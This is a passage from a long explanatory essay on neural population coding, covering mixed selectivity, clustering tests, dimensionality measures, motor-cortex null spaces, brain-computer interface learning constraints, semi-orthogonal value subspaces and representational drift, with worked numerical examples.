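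Only the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, passed the test. The test included only regions with at least 50 usable neurons, and going by the plots, at most 20 of the 43 regions had that many. Clustering weakened from sensory regions to those more involved in cognition, with a rank correlation of −0.63. It reappeared when the researchers pooled the unclustered regions across the whole cortex. It also reappeared in two of four smaller groups of regions, but not in the prefrontal group.

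SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026) describes the neurons in primary sensory regions as strong specialists, but the clustering results don't support this. The primary visual cortex contained clusters of similar neurons, which depended on block type, whisker movement, contrast and choice, but each cluster typically mixed sensory variables with others. The absence of clusters elsewhere counts against a simple division of labour, because neurons that each coded one of the eight variables would have formed clusters.

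To measure dimensionality, Posani and colleagues divided the trials into 16 conditions, one for each combination of image side, contrast, block and amount of whisker movement. They then calculated the participation ratio from the variances λ along the principal components of the average responses:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The ratio rose from sensory to cognitive regions (correlation 0.75) and was lower where clustering was stronger. If neurons fell into k perfect classes, each class would act like one large neuron, so the activity could occupy at most k dimensions.

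A second measure, shattering dimensionality, is the share of groupings of the conditions that a linear readout can separate. It was above 90% in every region, including those with clusters. The participation ratios were low by comparison, at roughly 2 to 6 out of a possible 15. The two results are compatible because a direction with little variance adds almost nothing to the participation ratio but can still let a readout separate two groups. An essay in The Transmitter makes a similar point about the wider argument over high and low dimensionality, attributing it more to differing definitions than to real disagreement. "Highly separable", in the final title, describes these results better than the preprint's "always high-dimensional".

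### What the verdict depends on

ALM is part of the secondary motor cortex, a region that didn't pass the test in the 2024 preprint. Part of the reason may be that the preprint had fewer neurons, about 320 per region on average before exclusions. Yang and colleagues clustered 7,340 neurons from ALM alone in their main dataset, and they write that they needed a large number to cover all the response profiles. Kaufman and colleagues warn that tests like ePAIRS quickly lose statistical power as the coding vectors get longer, so a negative result may only mean that any classes are weak. Noise in the estimated vectors would also make classes harder to detect.

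The neurons' time courses may also matter. Summing coefficients over the trial can give two neurons the same coding vector even if they respond to choice at different moments. Posani and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full time courses and found the same decline in clustering across the cortex. That supports the trend, but a larger sample could still reveal finer classes within a region.

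A simple task can make a neuron look more selective than it is. Vaccari and colleagues suggest that some supposedly selective neurons respond to mixtures of variables but haven't been tested thoroughly enough to show it. They suspect that even the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is a rare extreme in a continuous range of mixtures. Some populations have separate groups of neurons for one variable but mix others. In one paralysed patient, different neurons in a parietal area represented different body parts, but within each group, the side of the body and whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement were mixed at random.

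Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on the choice of variables. In an example from Kaufman and colleagues, a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward has mixed selectivity, but an experimenter who used the action's value as the variable might call it pure. Similarly, the ab neuron in the table can be described as a nonlinear mixture of colour and shape or as a pure detector of red circles. The dimensionality of the population doesn't depend on these labels, though it does depend on which conditions the experiment includes.

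Which cells researchers choose to study also affects the answer. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, a senior author of the mouse survey, argues that studies with a single electrode can miss quieter neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. Selecting units can have a similar effect in artificial networks, even though recording them requires no electrode. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 recurrent networks to choose between rewards. Most task-related units had mixed selectivity, but when the researchers kept only the most strongly tuned units, these fell into two clear groups for a given pair of variables, each group coding one of the two.

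Strict selection can produce such groups by itself. If two variables are uncorrelated, the shares of a unit's variance that they explain separately can't add up to more than 100%. Keeping only units with at least 90% of their variance explained by one variable therefore leaves at most 10% for the other and excludes all intermediate cases. The variables in these networks are partly correlated, so the limit is looser, but the same bias could affect recordings from animals.

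### Would a continuum make the axes arbitrary?

In one kind of population, rotated axes would serve as well as the neurons themselves, at least in what they encode. Suppose each neuron's coding vector is drawn independently from a single Gaussian distribution centred on zero. After a rotation, the coding vector of each new axis is a weighted sum of the old ones, with squared weights that add up to 1. These sums follow the same Gaussian distribution and are independent of one another, so nobody could tell the neurons from the rotated axes by looking at their responses.

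Failing to find classes is much weaker evidence than showing that a population is like this. PAIRS and ePAIRS use only the directions of the coding vectors, not their lengths. If 10 neurons out of 100 respond with strength 1, the rest are nearly silent, and all 100 coding vectors point in random directions, neither test will find any classes. The original axes would still be easy to recognise by their sparseness, because a random rotation would give the axes a typical strength of about 0.32. Studies that exclude weakly tuned neurons before testing for classes remove some of the evidence of this sparseness.

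A population's average response can also make the neurons' axes differ from randomly rotated ones. If most neurons fire more when a mouse moves its whiskers, rotated axes won't share that preference, because they combine neurons with both positive and negative weights, which largely cancel it out. Posani and colleagues modeled a population without classes as a Gaussian cloud with the same mean as the data, so even in that model the neurons' axes can differ from rotated ones.

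Orientation tuning is a more familiar example. Even if cells preferred every possible angle and formed no classes, each would still respond to a narrow range of angles, while an equal mixture of a cell that prefers vertical lines and one that prefers horizontal lines would respond to both. The cosine-tuned cells of the motor cortex also form a continuum, but mixtures of them look like ordinary cells. Whether neurons form classes therefore doesn't determine whether rotation would change the character of their responses. When researchers find classes, the case for the native axes is stronger, because a random rotation would mix the groups together.

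None of these tests measures a neuron's causal role. Anne Churchland, who helped collect the mouse data, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organise because its axons, the fibres that carry each neuron's output, don't need to be targeted precisely. But each neuron has an axon that reaches some cells and not others, as the rat neurons projecting to the striatum show. A rotated axis has no such connection of its own, so damaging one neuron can have effects that a study of coding vectors would not predict, even in a population without classes.

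## From 2013: subspaces with separate jobs, and geometry that depends on the input

The motor cortex projects to the spinal cord, and many of its neurons start firing well before a movement, at rates that depend on which movement is coming. Their axons reach the same cells before the movement as during it, yet the arm stays still while the animal waits. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, point out that synapses don't change radically within milliseconds, so the brain can't simply disconnect these neurons during the wait.

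One older answer was that preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to drive the muscles. Another was that inhibitory neurons block the output until the right moment. Kaufman and colleagues proposed instead that the neurons' effects on the muscles cancel out during preparation.

### How two active neurons can leave a muscle still

Suppose two neurons drive one muscle, and the drive to the muscle is the sum of their firing rates. The muscle stays still as long as the sum is 20.

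| State | Neuron A | Neuron B | Drive (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preparing reach 1 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Preparing reach 2 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Moving | 16 | 16 | 32 |

During preparation, each neuron changes its rate by 4 spikes per second, but the changes cancel. The difference between the two rates, 8 or −8, still distinguishes the two upcoming reaches. The null space of a readout consists of the directions along which the weighted changes sum to zero, here (1, −1). Activity in the null space is called output-null, and activity along (1, 1), which reaches the muscle, is called output-potent. If 100 neurons drive 10 independent outputs, their activity can vary along 90 dimensions without changing any output, so tuning can also drift over days while behaviour stays the same.

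Rotating the activity and the weights together also rotates the null space, so finding a null space is not evidence for or against the native axes. The native axes do impose one constraint, since neither neuron can fire at a negative rate. The two neurons can therefore only prepare movements between (20, 0) and (0, 20).

Kaufman and colleagues recorded from the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, which projects to it, while monkeys waited for a signal and then made straight or curved reaches. They fitted weights that predicted muscle activity from neural activity during the movement, then applied the same weights to neural activity from the waiting period. The predicted output was very small, so most of the waiting activity lay in the null space. Weights that predicted primary motor cortex activity from premotor activity gave a similar result.

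Lebedev (2017) sees a conflict between Kaufman's result and earlier findings on the population vector, which is also a weighted sum of firing rates. Georgopoulos and colleagues had found that this vector pointed towards the coming movement while the monkey waited, so some of the activity must have been output-potent for that sum. Lebedev suspects that gaze explains the difference. Kaufman's monkeys had to look at the centre of the screen during the wait, while Georgopoulos's could look at the target. Gaze direction affects neurons in both areas, so either result could be partly an effect of gaze. But the results don't strictly contradict each other, because the population vector weights neurons by their preferred directions rather than by their estimated effect on muscles.

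Cancellation is probably not the only way to hold back a movement. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of the monkey frontal cortex that controls smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving object. Preparatory firing there predicted the movement, which is evidence against a null space. They propose that this area sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so its activity has no effect until something moves. No one has ruled out a gate in the motor cortex either. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* acknowledges that a small class of inhibitory neurons could act as the gate and that the recordings could have missed them.

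### Planning and moving in different dimensions

A null space can overlap with the space that movement uses. Suppose movement activity varies along directions x and y, and the muscles depend only on x. Preparatory activity could avoid driving the muscles by varying along y, which movement also uses, or along a third direction, z, which movement does not use. Models of the motor cortex had assumed something like the first arrangement, but Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, found something much closer to the second.

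They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another during reaches to eight targets. They found the ten directions that captured the most variance during preparation and the ten that captured the most during movement. They measured the overlap with an alignment index, which is the preparatory variance that the movement directions capture, divided by the preparatory variance that the preparatory directions capture. The index is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, as in the two-neuron example, where preparation runs along (1, −1) and movement along (1, 1). It was close to zero in both monkeys.

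A low index is weak evidence on its own, because random directions can also produce one. If activity spreads evenly over 100 dimensions, ten random directions capture only 10% of the variance, but if it spreads over 20, they capture half. Elsayed and colleagues therefore drew random sets of directions using the covariance of their data. The real subspaces overlapped less than these random sets, and less than the subspaces in four existing models of the motor cortex.

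Most neurons were active in both periods and contributed to both subspaces, so the result did not come from separate groups of neurons for planning and moving, although such groups would have produced the same result. The similarity between two neurons' responses during preparation explained only about 10% of the variation in their similarity during movement. Rotated axes give the simpler description here. Turning the axes of the two-neuron example by 45 degrees produces one axis active only in preparation and another active only in movement, while each neuron takes part in both.

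The two stages are still linked. Elsayed and colleagues predicted the movement state from the preparatory state with a linear map, with an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. This is weak evidence that one state causes the other, because the eight targets lay on a circle. If both states varied smoothly with reach direction, a linear map would fit well even without a causal link. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* gives better evidence that preparation has a function. In that study, monkeys also made reaches whenever they chose and fast, nearly automatic ones. Activity appeared in the preparatory subspace before all of them, sometimes by only a few tens of milliseconds, so an enforced wait can't explain it.

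### A cursor that depends on chosen patterns

In most experiments, researchers have to guess which combinations of neurons matter downstream. With a brain–computer interface they know, because they decide how neural activity moves a cursor. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) used such an interface in *Neural constraints on learning* to test whether the usual patterns of activity limit what an animal can learn.

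Sadtler and colleagues had two monkeys control a cursor with the activity of 85 to 91 units in the primary motor cortex. Each unit was the stream of impulses that crossed a threshold on one electrode, so it could include impulses from several neurons. At the start of each day, the researchers used factor analysis to find a ten-dimensional linear subspace that captured how the units' activity rose and fell together. They called this subspace the intrinsic manifold. The decoder converted the units' activity into a position in the subspace, then converted that position into the cursor's velocity.

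Once the monkey could control the cursor well, the researchers changed one of these steps. A within-manifold change altered the second step, so that familiar patterns moved the cursor in new ways. An outside-manifold change altered the first step, so that good control required the units to vary together in unfamiliar ways.

A three-unit example shows the difference. Suppose units 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate and unit 3 varies independently, so the usual patterns have the form (a, a, b) and lie in a plane. If b set the cursor's velocity and the experimenter switches control to a, the monkey can still reach every velocity by reusing its old patterns. If the experimenter instead makes the velocity equal to unit 1's rate minus unit 2's, the cursor stays still until the monkey can make those units fire at different rates. The changes in the real experiment were less extreme, and the monkeys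 could still move the cursor after either kind.

The monkeys usually regained good control after within-manifold changes (42 sessions) but learned much less after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). The difference was significant in each animal. When the original decoder returned, performance dropped briefly after within-manifold changes, suggesting that the monkeys had adapted to them, but not after outside-manifold changes. Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change for how much they initially disrupted control, how far the decoder moved and how much individual units would need to change their preferred directions.

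This is strong evidence that the subspace reflects a real constraint over hours, though not a permanent one. According to Bayones and colleagues, monkeys in later experiments at first mostly attached existing patterns to new movements, but could produce new ones with longer training.

Sadtler and colleagues suggest that shared patterns may be better candidates than single neurons for the basic units of voluntary control. Their results support this in that monkeys struggled to change the relationships between units, but they don't settle how the units' own axes compare with rotated ones. With 90 units and a ten-dimensional subspace, an average of one-ninth of the squared length of each unit's axis lies inside the subspace. The same average holds for any other complete set of perpendicular axes. Moving along one unit's axis alone would therefore be hard, but so would moving along most other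 axes chosen without regard to the subspace.

The procedure wasn't completely neutral about the axes either. Factor analysis looks for structure that the units share, but it assumes that each unit has its own independent noise, and that assumption generally fails after a rotation.

### Stimulating a few neurons

Other experiments change the activity of chosen neurons directly. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond to a weak current in the whisker area of the cortex. They then made one neuron at a time fire a short burst. The rats responded more often than on trials with no stimulation, though the effect varied greatly between cells. On average, stimulating a neuron produced a response in only about 5% of trials.

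In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) used light to activate selected neurons in the same area in mice. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and their performance stopped improving at about 37.

These experiments rule out the idea that a neuron has an effect only as part of a large, coordinated pattern. They are consistent with a population readout, in which every neuron with a nonzero weight affects the result. Suppose a readout sums 100 neurons with weights of 0.1 each. Raising one neuron by 10 spikes per second changes the readout by 1, while raising all 100 by 1 spike per second, a change of the same length in activity space, changes it by 10. To show that the native axes have a special causal role, stimulation experiments, like ablation experiments, would need to compare those axes with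 mixed directions at equal strength.

The tasks also show little about what the neurons represent, because the animals had learned to report artificial activity in that part of the cortex. A neuron could help them do that no matter what it normally responds to.

### The same evidence in two contexts

A subspace that describes activity in one context may not describe it in another. People who study language models are now interested in such input-dependent subspaces, but neuroscientists encountered the problem earlier, in tasks where an animal has to use the same stimulus in different ways.

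Mante and colleagues (2013) showed monkeys clouds of dots that varied in motion and colour. A cue indicated which feature to judge. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each neuron in the prefrontal cortex depended on motion, colour and choice. Together, the neurons' weights for one variable define a direction in activity space. Bayones and colleagues explain that motion, colour and choice had distinct directions. Evidence about the irrelevant feature still entered the population, but it did not accumulate along the choice direction.

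Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same task to see how this could work. The network stored its decision on a line attractor, a line of states where activity does not change when no input arrives. Evidence moved the state along the line by s·u, where u is the input and s is a set of weights called the selection vector.

For example, suppose the input has one coordinate for motion and one for colour, and the dots give (3, −2). When the network has to judge motion, s is (1, 0) and the state moves by 3. When it has to judge colour, s is (0, 1) and the state moves by −2, so the same input leads to the opposite choice. The input directions stay the same in both contexts, but the recurrent connections act on them differently. This mechanism came from a trained network and is a hypothesis about the prefrontal cortex, but it shows that behaviour can depend on context without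 the stimulus code rotating.

In other cases the code does rotate. Libby and Buschman (2021) recorded from the auditory cortex of mice that heard sequences of sounds. The population represented the current sound and the memory of a recent one along perpendicular directions, so a new sound interfered less with the memory. Some neurons, which they called stable, preferred the same sound during hearing and remembering, while others, which they called switching, reversed their preference.

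One neuron of each kind is enough to make the two codes perpendicular. If the direction that represents a sound is (1, 1) while the mouse hears it, reversing the second neuron's preference gives (1, −1) for the memory, which is perpendicular to the first. One neuron that responds only to current sounds and another that responds only to remembered ones would also give perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotation turns one arrangement into the other, so we can tell which one the brain uses from the individual neurons but not from the angle between the codes.

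### Which offer was on the left?

Perpendicular codes reduce interference but make it harder to apply what is learned from one code to the other. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023), Johnston, Fine and colleagues examined this problem in monkeys that chose between gambles. Two offers, each with some probability of a juice reward, appeared one after the other on opposite sides of a screen, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. It had to remember both values and which side each belonged to, which is a version of the binding problem.

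An example with three imaginary neurons shows what the brain gains and loses. Each number is the increase in a neuron's firing rate when an offer's value rises by 1.

| Neuron | Offer on the left | Offer on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The columns are the value directions for the two sides, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their correlation, meaning their dot product after scaling each to length 1, is 0.5, so the angle between them is 60 degrees. If the responses to two offers add, an offer of 3 on the left and 1 on the right gives the pattern (4, 3, 1), and swapping the offers gives (4, 1, 3). Neuron A's response is the same in both cases, so only the responses of B and C distinguish them.

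Generalisation depends on neuron A. A readout that has learned the value of left offers might use the weights (1, 1, 0). It gives 6 for a left offer of 3 and 3 for a right offer of 3. It is less sensitive to the value of right offers but still ranks them correctly. Without neuron A, it would give zero for every right offer.

Without noise, a linear readout can recover both values at any correlation c strictly between −1 and 1. But if every neuron has equal, independent noise and the value directions have length 1, the variance of each recovered value is proportional to 1/(1 − c²). Compared with perpendicular directions, a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance by a third, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it more than five times as large.

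Johnston and colleagues analysed 929 neurons from five areas involved in reward. In all five, the correlation between the left and right value directions was lower than noise alone would produce if the true directions were identical (p < 0.001). The correlation was significantly above zero in every area except the posterior cingulate cortex. In most areas, therefore, the subspaces were "semi-orthogonal", meaning neither parallel nor perpendicular.

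The separation came from differences between single neurons. In 10% to 19% of the neurons, depending on the area, the best model was one in which the side of the screen changed the effect of value. For the two value directions to separate, side has to affect different neurons differently. If every neuron responded half as strongly to value on the right, all of them would show an interaction, but the directions would still be parallel. Rotating the axes leaves the angle between the directions unchanged but can change the share of axes with an interaction, since a random rotation would give nearly every axis some interaction.

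To analyse the trade-off, Johnston and colleagues sorted offers into high and low values, giving four combinations of value and side. They described the four corresponding points as a rectangle, which represents value and side independently, plus a displacement of each point from that rectangle. Errors about which value belongs to which side depend only on how large the displacements are relative to the noise. Errors from applying one side's readout to the other increase with the displacements and decrease as the rectangle gets longer along its value axis.

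Most areas had a substantial amount of both. The ventral striatum had no significant displacement, so its code suits generalisation, while the code in the posterior cingulate cortex favoured binding. Johnston and colleagues tested generalisation directly by training classifiers on left offers and applying them to right offers. The error rates nearly matched the theory's predictions. They had no equally direct measurement of binding errors in the neural activity.

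The population encoded the first and second offers similarly when each was on the screen. But while the second offer was present, the population encoded the value of the remembered first offer along a different direction from the value of the second, and the correlation between the two directions was not significantly different from zero. Johnston and colleagues find this surprising because separating the values loses the benefits of a shared value code. They suggest that the separation may help the monkey compare the two offers.

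### When a subspace is a product of the method

Some of these directions could be perpendicular because of the analysis method. Principal component analysis always produces perpendicular components, so finding them in one analysis is not evidence that the neural activity is organized that way. Bayones and colleagues give more weight to separation between directions that researchers estimated independently, such as the preparatory and movement subspaces.

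Noise is harder to avoid, and it makes parallel directions look further apart. Suppose a value direction is identical on the left and right, and each estimate of it has a correlation of 0.7 with the true direction. If the errors are independent, the two estimates will have a correlation of about 0.49 with each other, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the subspaces are semi-orthogonal. Johnston and colleagues therefore compared their correlations with a noise ceiling. For the same reason, a correlation that isn't significantly above zero doesn't prove that two codes are perpendicular.

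The definition of dimensionality matters too. Take a population with total variance 100, of which three directions account for 50, 20 and 10, and the remaining 20 is spread evenly over 40 other directions. Its dimensionality could be any of the following:

| Measure | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Directions needed for 80% of the variance | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 3.3 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 23 |
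| Directions with any variance | 43 |

The first criterion might reasonably suit someone who wants a compact description, and the last someone who wants to know what a downstream area could recover. Sadtler and colleagues used another criterion, how well factor analysis predicted activity it had not been fitted to. Their estimates ranged from 4 to 16 dimensions across days, averaging about 10, and they warn that these estimates don't establish the true dimensionality of the motor cortex.

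The task also limits how many dimensions researchers can find. With eight reach targets, the average responses at any one moment can differ along at most seven dimensions, however many neurons are recorded. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that low-dimensional experiments may be one reason low-dimensional activity is so common, although the connections between neurons could produce it too. Bayones and colleagues mention evidence that the motor cortex has more freedom than current decoders use, because it can flexibly control individual motor units (single spinal neurons and the muscle fibres they drive).

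### Information that nothing uses

Even a well-established subspace may have no role in behaviour. In the dots task, an experimenter could decode the colour of the dots while the monkey was judging motion, although colour had little influence on the monkey's choice. Decoding information accurately therefore doesn't show that another part of the brain uses it.

Lebedev raises the same problem about the null space. Kaufman and colleagues treated their regression weights as estimates of real connections, but the neurons and muscles might vary together because both receive a common input. Some neurons in the motor cortex are correlated with arm muscles even when researchers can't find a fast connection between them. Decoders also tend to fail when the task changes a lot, such as from walking forwards to backwards, which suggests they haven't captured how the cortex causes movement.

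Elsayed and colleagues' finding makes the regression harder to interpret. If the preparatory dimensions are nearly inactive during movement, data from that period contain little information about how they affect the muscles. The muscles stay still during preparation, but a gate further along the pathway could also explain that by blocking the signal.

Johnston and colleagues looked for a link to behaviour by training a decoder to recover which side had the better offer. When the monkey chose the worse offer, the decoder's evidence for the correct side was weaker in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, but not in a third area. The posterior cingulate result comes from only two sessions. An earlier version of the study, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2022), reported that monkeys made more poor choices in sessions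 where the left and right subspaces were less separate. Both findings fit the idea that the brain uses these subspaces to bind value to position, but lapses of attention could also explain them, just as they could explain the mistakes in Rigotti and colleagues' memory task.

With a brain–computer interface, experimenters know exactly how neural activity moves the cursor. *Constraints on neural redundancy* used one to study activity in neural dimensions that had no effect on the cursor. This activity was closely tied to activity in the dimensions that did move the cursor, even though it could have varied freely or settled at whatever level used the least energy without changing the cursor's movement. An experimenter could therefore predict a good deal about that movement from dimensions that had no influence on it.

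## From 2017: neurons that change their tuning while behaviour stays the same

Studies of tuning and subspaces usually assume that a neuron's role lasts at least as long as the experiment. For decades few researchers could check this over weeks, because they usually recorded different neurons each day. When better microscopes and electrodes let them follow the same cells, they found that in some brain areas the cells' tuning changed a great deal while the animals kept performing just as well.

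Representational drift is a gradual change in how neurons respond while the stimulus, the task and the animal's performance stay the same. Researchers can measure it by comparing each neuron's tuning across days, for example by counting how many cells still fire at the same place in a maze. They can also treat the population's response to a stimulus as a vector and compare the vectors from two days by their correlation or angle. Or they can fit a decoder on one day, keep its weights fixed and measure how fast its accuracy falls on later days. Each method also needs a comparison within a single day, because neurons vary from trial to trial.

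The tuning measure depends on using individual neurons as the axes, but the other two would give the same results after the same rotation of every day's recordings. A failing decoder therefore shows that the code has changed, but not that neurons are the wrong axes for describing it.

### A maze and a set of smells

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where the wall colour at the start determined whether turning left or right earned a reward. They already knew the task and rarely made mistakes. In other mice, suppressing activity in this area cut performance from about 85% correct to just above chance, so the task seems to depend on the area.

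On any given day, different neurons fired at different places, and together they covered the whole maze. Over the following weeks, most of these cells lost or changed their preferred place, while others gained one, so the share of cells with a preferred place stayed about the same. Tuning to the type of trial changed in a similar way. On a typical day, 29% of active neurons carried information about whether the mouse was on a left-turn or right-turn trial. Among neurons that the researchers identified on at least 15 days, only about 2% carried this information on every day they were identified. Cells mostly gained or lost a preference for one trial type, and fewer than 5% switched to the opposite one.

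The change was even more thorough in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) tracked 379 units in six mice for 32 days. (These figures come from the preprint; *Nature* published the final version in June 2021.) Every eight days, the mice smelled each of four or eight odours seven times. The researchers then checked how well the size of each unit's responses on one day predicted their size on another.

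| Days between tests | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Same day | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 0.08 |

Only 2.8% of units responded stably to the whole set of odours. After allowing for variation within a day, the population's response to an odour rotated by an average of 1.3 degrees per day. Guessing would have identified 25% of odours. A classifier trained on neural activity from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74% on the first day, but only 33% on day 32.

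Most of these mice had no task, so there was little behaviour to compare over time. But in a separate test, mice learned that one odour came with a shock, and they kept trying to escape from that odour throughout the experiment. Its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours.

The mice may have recognised the odour without the piriform cortex. The olfactory bulb, which supplies the piriform cortex's input, also sends signals to several other areas, and *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that the responses of single bulb neurons stay relatively stable over months. The parietal study is better evidence that an animal can rely on a drifting area, because suppressing that area disrupted the behaviour.

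### What a fixed readout loses

One proposed explanation is that the drift falls in the null space of whatever reads the area's activity, meaning the directions of change that don't affect the readout. Driscoll and colleagues argue that the neurons' changes don't need to be coordinated for this to happen, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given readout. With 1,000 neurons and a three-dimensional coding subspace, a change in a random direction puts an average of 0.3% of its variance (3/1,000) into that subspace.

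Drift may be less harmless than that calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that new activity is added to the old without replacing any of it. Suppose a stimulus produces a response of length 1 along a readout's weights w, which also have length 1. Adding a perpendicular change of length 1.73 turns the response by 60 degrees and doubles its length, while the readout still gives 1. Neither the parietal nor the piriform recordings showed such growth. Neurons that lost responses roughly offset those that gained them.

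If the response turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length, the readout gives

w·x = cos 60° = 0.5

The readout loses half the signal, and it would lose all of it if the coding direction turned 90 degrees. A quarter of the squared change lies along the original coding direction, compared with 0.1% for a random change among 1,000 neurons.

The loss also depends on the readout's initial direction. A readout halfway between two days' coding directions, 60 degrees apart, keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the signal on each day. This kind of compromise keeps less of the signal as the number of different coding directions grows. If the codes on ten days were mutually perpendicular, a single readout that kept the same share of the signal each day would keep at most 32%.

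### How much the readout has to adjust

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) looked for compromise readouts in Driscoll's recordings. The analysis used data from four mice, with 101 to 146 neurons tracked over periods of 7 to 15 days, and decoded the mouse's position, speed and heading. In a maze 4.5 metres long, a decoder fitted and tested on the same day had an average position error of 47 cm, compared with about 150 cm by chance. The error grew when the decoder was applied to other days.

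They then fitted one decoder to all the days. It performed significantly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately, but much better than random drift at the same rate would have allowed. In three of the four mice, simulated drift matched this result when they confined the drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of those available.

So some of the drift was harmless to a well-chosen readout, but it wasn't confined to the null space. Rule and colleagues scored the drift's alignment with various directions on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The drift's alignment was 0.36 with the directions in which activity normally varies from trial to trial, and 0.15 with the directions that encode location. The second score is low, but random drift would rarely have scored above 0.07. These scores are not percentages of the drift, so they don't show exactly how much of it was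 harmless.

Changing the decoder's weights by roughly 12% to 25% between sessions was enough for it to match the daily decoders. A simple learning rule that corrects each weight using its input and the readout's latest error did about as well as the single decoder fitted to all the days, with changes of about 10% per day. Under random drift, the same rule would have needed changes of 93% per day. Pooling 1,238 cells from different mice reduced the required change to below 4%, so a real neuron with thousands of inputs might need to adjust very little.

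Both methods use information that the brain may not have, which makes this less reassuring. The single decoder's weights were fitted to data from later days as well as earlier ones, and an animal's brain can't use future data. The learning rule avoids that problem but needs the mouse's true position to calculate its error. Rule and colleagues suggest that the brain gets error signals from mismatches with the outside world and between its own areas, which is plausible but untested here.

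Schoonover and colleagues trained a classifier on activity in the piriform cortex from several earlier days and tested it on a later one. The extra training days didn't help. This may mean that the area has no stable readout of smell, or only that a few test days and a sample of the neurons weren't enough to find one.

### Stable movements and stable motor neurons

Another way to look for stability is to compare the paths that population activity takes, ignoring individual neurons. Gallego, Perich and colleagues did this in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020), using recordings from six monkeys that made the same reaches over periods of about 20 days to two years. The implanted electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so the axes of the population space changed.

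For each day, they used principal component analysis to reduce the activity to a few dimensions, ten for the primary motor cortex. They then aligned the activity across days with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of signals as correlated as possible. In one monkey, the aligned activity from different days was 93% as similar as activity from two blocks of trials on the same day, compared with 38% without alignment. A decoder trained to predict hand velocity on one day also worked almost as well on aligned activity from another day.

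This is good evidence that the motor cortex repeats the same population activity, up to a linear transformation, whenever the monkey repeats a movement. But it provides very little evidence about whether single neurons drift, because alignment would remove the effects of drift, if they were linear, and would equally remove the effects of recording a new sample of perfectly stable neurons. The decoder also isn't fixed in the same sense as before. Its weights don't change, but the alignment has to be recalculated from each new day's activity, which adjusts the decoder's input instead.

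Recordings that follow the same motor neurons over time favour the simpler explanation. In rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, single neurons in the motor cortex and the striatum kept nearly the same activity patterns for weeks. Slow changes in parts of the movement that didn't affect the reward could account for the little drift that remained. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* also describes codes for learned movements as considerably stable over days, though some neurons were highly unstable. Other studies of the motor cortex have found that tuning shifts, so the question remains open, but stable population activity there doesn't require individual neurons to be unstable.

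### The same neurons, stable for gratings and unstable for films

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, found that the responses of the same cells could be stable or unstable over time, depending on the stimulus. Once a week for five to seven weeks, they showed 12 mice moving stripes (gratings) in 12 orientations and a 30-second film of natural scenes. About 20% of the neurons responded reliably to both the gratings and the film.

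To measure drift, they compared how well a neuron's responses correlated within a session (CCws) and between sessions (CCbs):

drift index = (CCws − CCbs) / (CCws + CCbs)

A neuron with correlations of 0.8 within a session and 0.4 between sessions would score 0.33. A neuron that responded as consistently across weeks as within a session would score 0.

Responses to gratings hardly changed. Over four to six weeks, 96% of the orientation-tuned neurons kept their preferred orientation to within one step of the series. The same population's responses to the film changed more, with peaks at particular moments appearing and disappearing from week to week. Among neurons that responded to both, the drift index was higher for the film in every later session. Cutting the film into short clips, or showing the gratings without gaps, didn't remove the difference. The difference was small or absent in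 three of the mice, and Marks and Goard couldn't identify why.

They suspect that the wiring explains it. Neurons that prefer the same orientation have many connections with one another, which could keep their tuning stable, whereas neurons that happen to respond to the same moment of a film probably don't have many. Gratings may also be too simple to show the drift. They vary in only a few ways, so a neuron's responses to other features of an image could change without affecting its orientation tuning. In either case, "this neuron prefers vertical edges" can remain true for weeks while a fuller description of the neuron becomes inaccurate.

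### Behaviour, lost neurons and smells in the maze

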